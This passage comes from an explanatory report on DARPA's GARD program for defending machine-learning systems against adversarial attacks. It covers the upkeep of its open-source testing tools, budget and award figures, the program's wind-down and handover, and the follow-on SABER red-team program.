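Draper had a military reason for helping civilian developers. If most cars in a city drove themselves, an enemy could bring the city to a standstill by attacking private cars. Software also crosses borders, so protecting only American products would leave gaps. Draper wanted defenses in use before large attacks began, because conventional cybersecurity had spent years catching up with attackers. If developers all used ART's interface, they could quickly adopt a new defense when someone found a new attack.

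Public testing tools could also help regulators and insurers. Draper argued that neither group could judge how much accuracy to give up for robustness without measuring the risk.

The comparison with cryptography is weak in one respect, as Draper partly acknowledged, because AI researchers have no equivalent to key length, which cryptographers can relate to the security a key provides. Open tools also give attackers ready-made software. GARD limited that risk by including only published attacks, so the release mostly made known methods easier to use.

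Draper hoped that a community of users would maintain the tools after DARPA's funding ended, with IBM and Two Six organizing the work. ART has come closest to this. On 21 January 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues found that only five of the 28 tools they studied, including ART, had changes to their main code in the previous 180 days. They estimated that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years, and ART was already more than eight years old. IBM had contributed ART to the Linux Foundation's AI and data group in June 2020, which gave it a host outside GARD. IBM has also built HEART, an extension of ART for US defense testers.

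ART's developers took an average of 173 days to resolve a reported issue, compared with less than 52 days for each of the other four active tools. ART had handled far more issues, which may explain part of the difference.

The original Armory is no longer maintained. Its last change was on 19 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and Two Six directs new users to its successor, armory-library. The successor is easier to build into other software but currently focuses on inference-time attacks, with poisoning planned for later. Three developers made 73 changes to it in one year, but these figures are undated, so they don't show whether work continued in 2026. Ecosyste.ms recorded 227 monthly downloads of the old version and 61 of the new one, so not all users had moved over.

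APRICOT needs little upkeep because it is a fixed set of photographs, but MITRE designed its patches for detectors available in 2019. It is unclear whether Google still maintains the self-study repository.

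## What GARD cost and how it ended

GARD almost certainly cost tens of millions of dollars. DARPA requested $17.2 million for it in fiscal 2020, and over the life of the program it committed about $11 million to three university teams. The yearly figures below omit fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2023, so they don't give an exact total.

### How to read a DARPA budget book

Each year DARPA publishes a justification book to explain its budget request to Congress. The book gives figures for three fiscal years: the last one completed, the one in progress and the one DARPA is requesting money for. A US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2020 ran from October 2019 to September 2020.

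A requested sum is what the president asked for, and an enacted sum is what Congress approved. An actual sum is what remained after later cuts and transfers. It appears two budget books after the request, so the actual sum for fiscal 2020 is in the fiscal 2022 book.

These revisions can be large. GARD's money came from Defense Research Sciences, a program element (a numbered line in the defense budget) that pays for much of DARPA's basic research. In March 2019, DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019) lowered the element's fiscal 2018 figure from $432.3 million to $403.4 million. Congress had cut $14.5 million, DARPA had moved $2.6 million elsewhere, and $11.8 million had gone to research programs for small businesses.

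The element's funding shrank similarly while GARD was running. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists $404.4 million as the enacted amount for fiscal 2023 in an edition based on the fiscal 2024 budget, but a later edition lists the actual amount as $377.0 million. The amount requested for GARD is therefore only a rough guide to what the program received.

### GARD in the budget

DARPA listed GARD under the element's Math and Computer Sciences project (CCS-02). The March 2019 budget book shows nothing for GARD in fiscal 2018, $6.1 million in fiscal 2019 and a request for $17.244 million in fiscal 2020, about 8% of the $220.8 million requested for the whole project. Machine Common Sense, Learning with Less Labels and Safe Documents, three other programs on AI and software, also received their first funding in fiscal 2019. GARD's fiscal 2020 request was the largest of the four, as DARPA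 requested between $14.0 million and $16.8 million for each of the others.

The $6.1 million was for fiscal 2019, which ended more than two months before the first known GARD award. DARPA could still have spent it on the awards it made that winter, because Congress normally gives the Defense Department two years to commit research money. The agency had planned to identify the causes of vulnerability and develop measures of robustness in fiscal 2019, then develop defenses and build the testbed in fiscal 2020. It also wanted to use the testbed for open competitions.

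In the book, DARPA also described GARD as expanding on technical challenges it had met in Lifelong Learning Machines, an earlier program on systems that keep learning while in use. Hava Siegelmann managed both programs. DARPA did not name the challenges, but an obvious one is that an attacker can feed false data to a system that learns from whatever it encounters.

One sentence in the entry refers to techniques developed under "RAIAD" instead of GARD. This looks like an earlier name that DARPA forgot to replace. DARPA doesn't spell out the acronym, but it could stand for "Robust AI Against Deception".

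The table shows GARD's known figures alongside those for the whole program element. The element's figures come from HigherGov. GARD's figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025 come from DefenseScoop, which took them from later justification books.

| Fiscal year | GARD | Status of GARD figure | Whole program element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.1 million | Enacted year, as DARPA divided the money in March 2019 | $423.9 million (actual) |
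| 2020 | $17.244 million | Requested | $427.8 million (actual) |
| 2021 | Missing | | $449.3 million (actual) |
| 2022 | Missing | | $424.3 million (actual) |
| 2023 | Missing | | $377.0 million (actual) |
| 2024 | $10 million | Requested | $280.5 million (actual) |
| 2025 | None | Requested | $293.1 million (enacted) |
| 2026 | Program over | | $0 (requested) |

The figures for the three missing years would have covered most of GARD's research, so adding up the rest would give a misleading total. The element's figures can't fill the gap, because they don't show how DARPA divided the money among its programs. The element's funding fell by a third between fiscal 2022 and 2024, but GARD may have lost a larger or smaller share.

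The missing sums should be in DARPA's budget justification books. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Budget Estimates* (2023) lists DARPA's book as Volume 1 of the set for defense-wide research. The fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions should contain the actual figures for the three missing years, and the fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2026 editions should contain those for 2019, 2020 and 2024.

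DARPA probably continued to do basic research despite the zero for fiscal 2026. Forecast International, a defense market research company, reported in January 2026 that DARPA's fiscal 2026 request included roughly $1.9 billion for projects previously in another part of its budget. DARPA had evidently moved existing work to new budget lines and may have done the same with Defense Research Sciences. The change did not affect GARD, which had already ended.

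### The known awards

Federal spending records give the value of three GARD awards, all cooperative agreements with universities or research institutes. The amounts are obligations, meaning money the government has legally committed to pay.

| Recipient | Start | End | First amount | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | 30 Jan 2020 | 16 May 2024 | $880,000 | $4,859,695 |
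| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | 6 Dec 2019 | 16 Feb 2024 | $174,000 | $3,088,765 |
| University of Maryland | 12 Dec 2019 | 15 May 2024 | $186,000 | $3,077,884 |

DARPA paid for the work in stages. Each agreement began with a base period of 12 months, the planned length of Phase 1, and DARPA added time and money later. DARPA could therefore drop a team or change its funding between phases without breaking an agreement.

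It also means the same award can appear to have very different values. UMIACS reported that Maryland would receive $3.1 million over four years, but DARPA had initially committed only $186,000. The final figure in HigherGov's record is almost exactly the announced amount, so Maryland seems to have received its full planned funding.

Intel described its four-year award only as "multimillion-dollar". Georgia Tech also announced a four-year, multimillion-dollar award, but it was for the same joint project with Intel, so adding the two would count the money twice. No amounts are known for Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, Google Research or the University of Chicago.

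### Why the awards and the budget don't match

The three known awards total $11.0 million, or about $2.6 million a year if spread evenly over their terms. That is 15% of what DARPA requested for fiscal 2020. The difference does not suggest misspending, because the comparison leaves out most of the awards to GARD's partners, who numbered about 15 according to Bruce Draper. GARD also had to pay for an evaluator and the testbed, and DARPA may have received less than it requested.

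Even a full list of awards might not add up to the budget. A budget line covers a program's funding for one year, but an award can draw on several years' money, and DARPA can commit funds in one fiscal year and pay them out in the next. An award's value can also include money that the recipient passes on to others. HigherGov's page for the Toyota institute has a section for subgrants, so the institute may not have kept all of its $3.1 million.

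The spending records also don't connect the awards to GARD's budget line. They list only the account for defense-wide research, which also funds other bodies such as the Missile Defense Agency. The breakdowns by type of spending are unreliable too. Maryland's covers only $1.9 million of its $3.1 million, and the Toyota institute's puts a single category at 207% of the total.

### When GARD ended

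GARD was originally scheduled to finish at the end of November 2023, but the known awards ran longer. The Toyota institute's award ended in February 2024, and Maryland's and Southern California's ended on 15 and 16 May. Counted from their own start dates, the three awards lasted two to five months longer than the planned 48 months. Mid-May 2024 is therefore the latest documented end of GARD research, although some of the extra time may have gone into final reports. There may also have been later awards, since most of the contracts are not in these records.

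DARPA requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, when the original schedule had only two months left. DefenseScoop reported that, according to the justification books, GARD would wind down that fiscal year and pass its results to other parts of the Defense Department, so some of the money was probably for the handover. DARPA requested nothing for GARD for fiscal 2025 because the work was finishing.

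### What DARPA handed over

At an online event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies on 27 March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, announced that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had received some of GARD's tools and capabilities. The Defense Department had set up the CDAO in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI.

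In the remarks DefenseScoop quoted, Turek mentioned the open-source tools and new algorithms, some of which GARD's teams had developed with Google researchers, but he did not list what the CDAO had received. The tools were available to anyone, so the CDAO could already have downloaded that part of the handover. DARPA could still help by explaining and adapting them.

The tools needed adapting because GARD had excluded military systems and datasets. Turek expected the Defense Department to customize them for its own needs. A defense that protects a classifier of ordinary photographs may fail on images from a military sensor, so users would have to test it on such images before relying on it.

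DARPA chose the CDAO because it could reach the whole department. Turek said that DARPA works on technologies very early in their development, and that the CDAO could provide shared resources and a place to go for help.

There is little evidence of what happened next. Turek called GARD's defenses state of the art but gave no test scores and named no military system that used them. In May 2022, the Pentagon's office for operational testing had published a web page describing GARD and listing DARPA as its sponsor. Military testers could therefore have known about the program almost two years before Turek spoke, but the page is not evidence that they used GARD's tools.

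HEART, the version of IBM's toolbox for US defense testers, is better evidence because it shows that software GARD had supported was adapted for military testing. But a tester can use HEART to find weaknesses in a system without adding any of GARD's defenses to it. It is not publicly known whether a GARD defense protects any system in military use.

### SABER

DARPA returned to the subject with SABER, a program to test the security of battlefield AI, and invited proposals in March 2025. Its central aim is to create a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The team is meant to combine attacks on AI models with physical attacks, cyberattacks and electronic warfare (interference with signals such as radio and radar).

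SABER was active in early 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of a federal award notice, records a $3,888,370 contract with a New Hampshire unit of the defense company BAE Systems. DARPA awarded it on 1 February 2026, about 11 months after soliciting proposals, compared with about ten months for the first known GARD award.

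GARD used testing to measure the defenses that other teams built, whereas SABER's main product is the ability to attack and assess a system. Unlike GARD, SABER deals directly with military systems, and its red team has to consider how an enemy might reach the AI without a carefully designed patch, such as by jamming a drone's sensors or breaking into its software.

SABER is also more a next step after GARD than a repeat of it. GARD's teams could show that a defense worked on a public dataset, but a commander needs to know whether a particular system will work when someone is trying to defeat it. A red team can help determine that without the general theory GARD sought, but its findings apply mainly to the systems it has tested and the attacks it has tried.

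The known awards also differ in legal form. The three GARD awards with published values were cooperative agreements, which the government uses to support an outside organization's work while staying closely involved. BAE's is a cost-reimbursement contract, under which the government buys research and pays the company's allowable costs. The notice cites a rule that covers research requiring an unknown amount of effort. GARD also used contracts, including the one with Two Six for the testbed, so legal form does not consistently distinguish the programs.

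BAE's $3.9 million contract is worth more than either Maryland or the Toyota institute received from GARD in over four years. But it is a poor guide to the size of SABER, because it is a single contract and DARPA may add money to it, as it did with GARD's awards.
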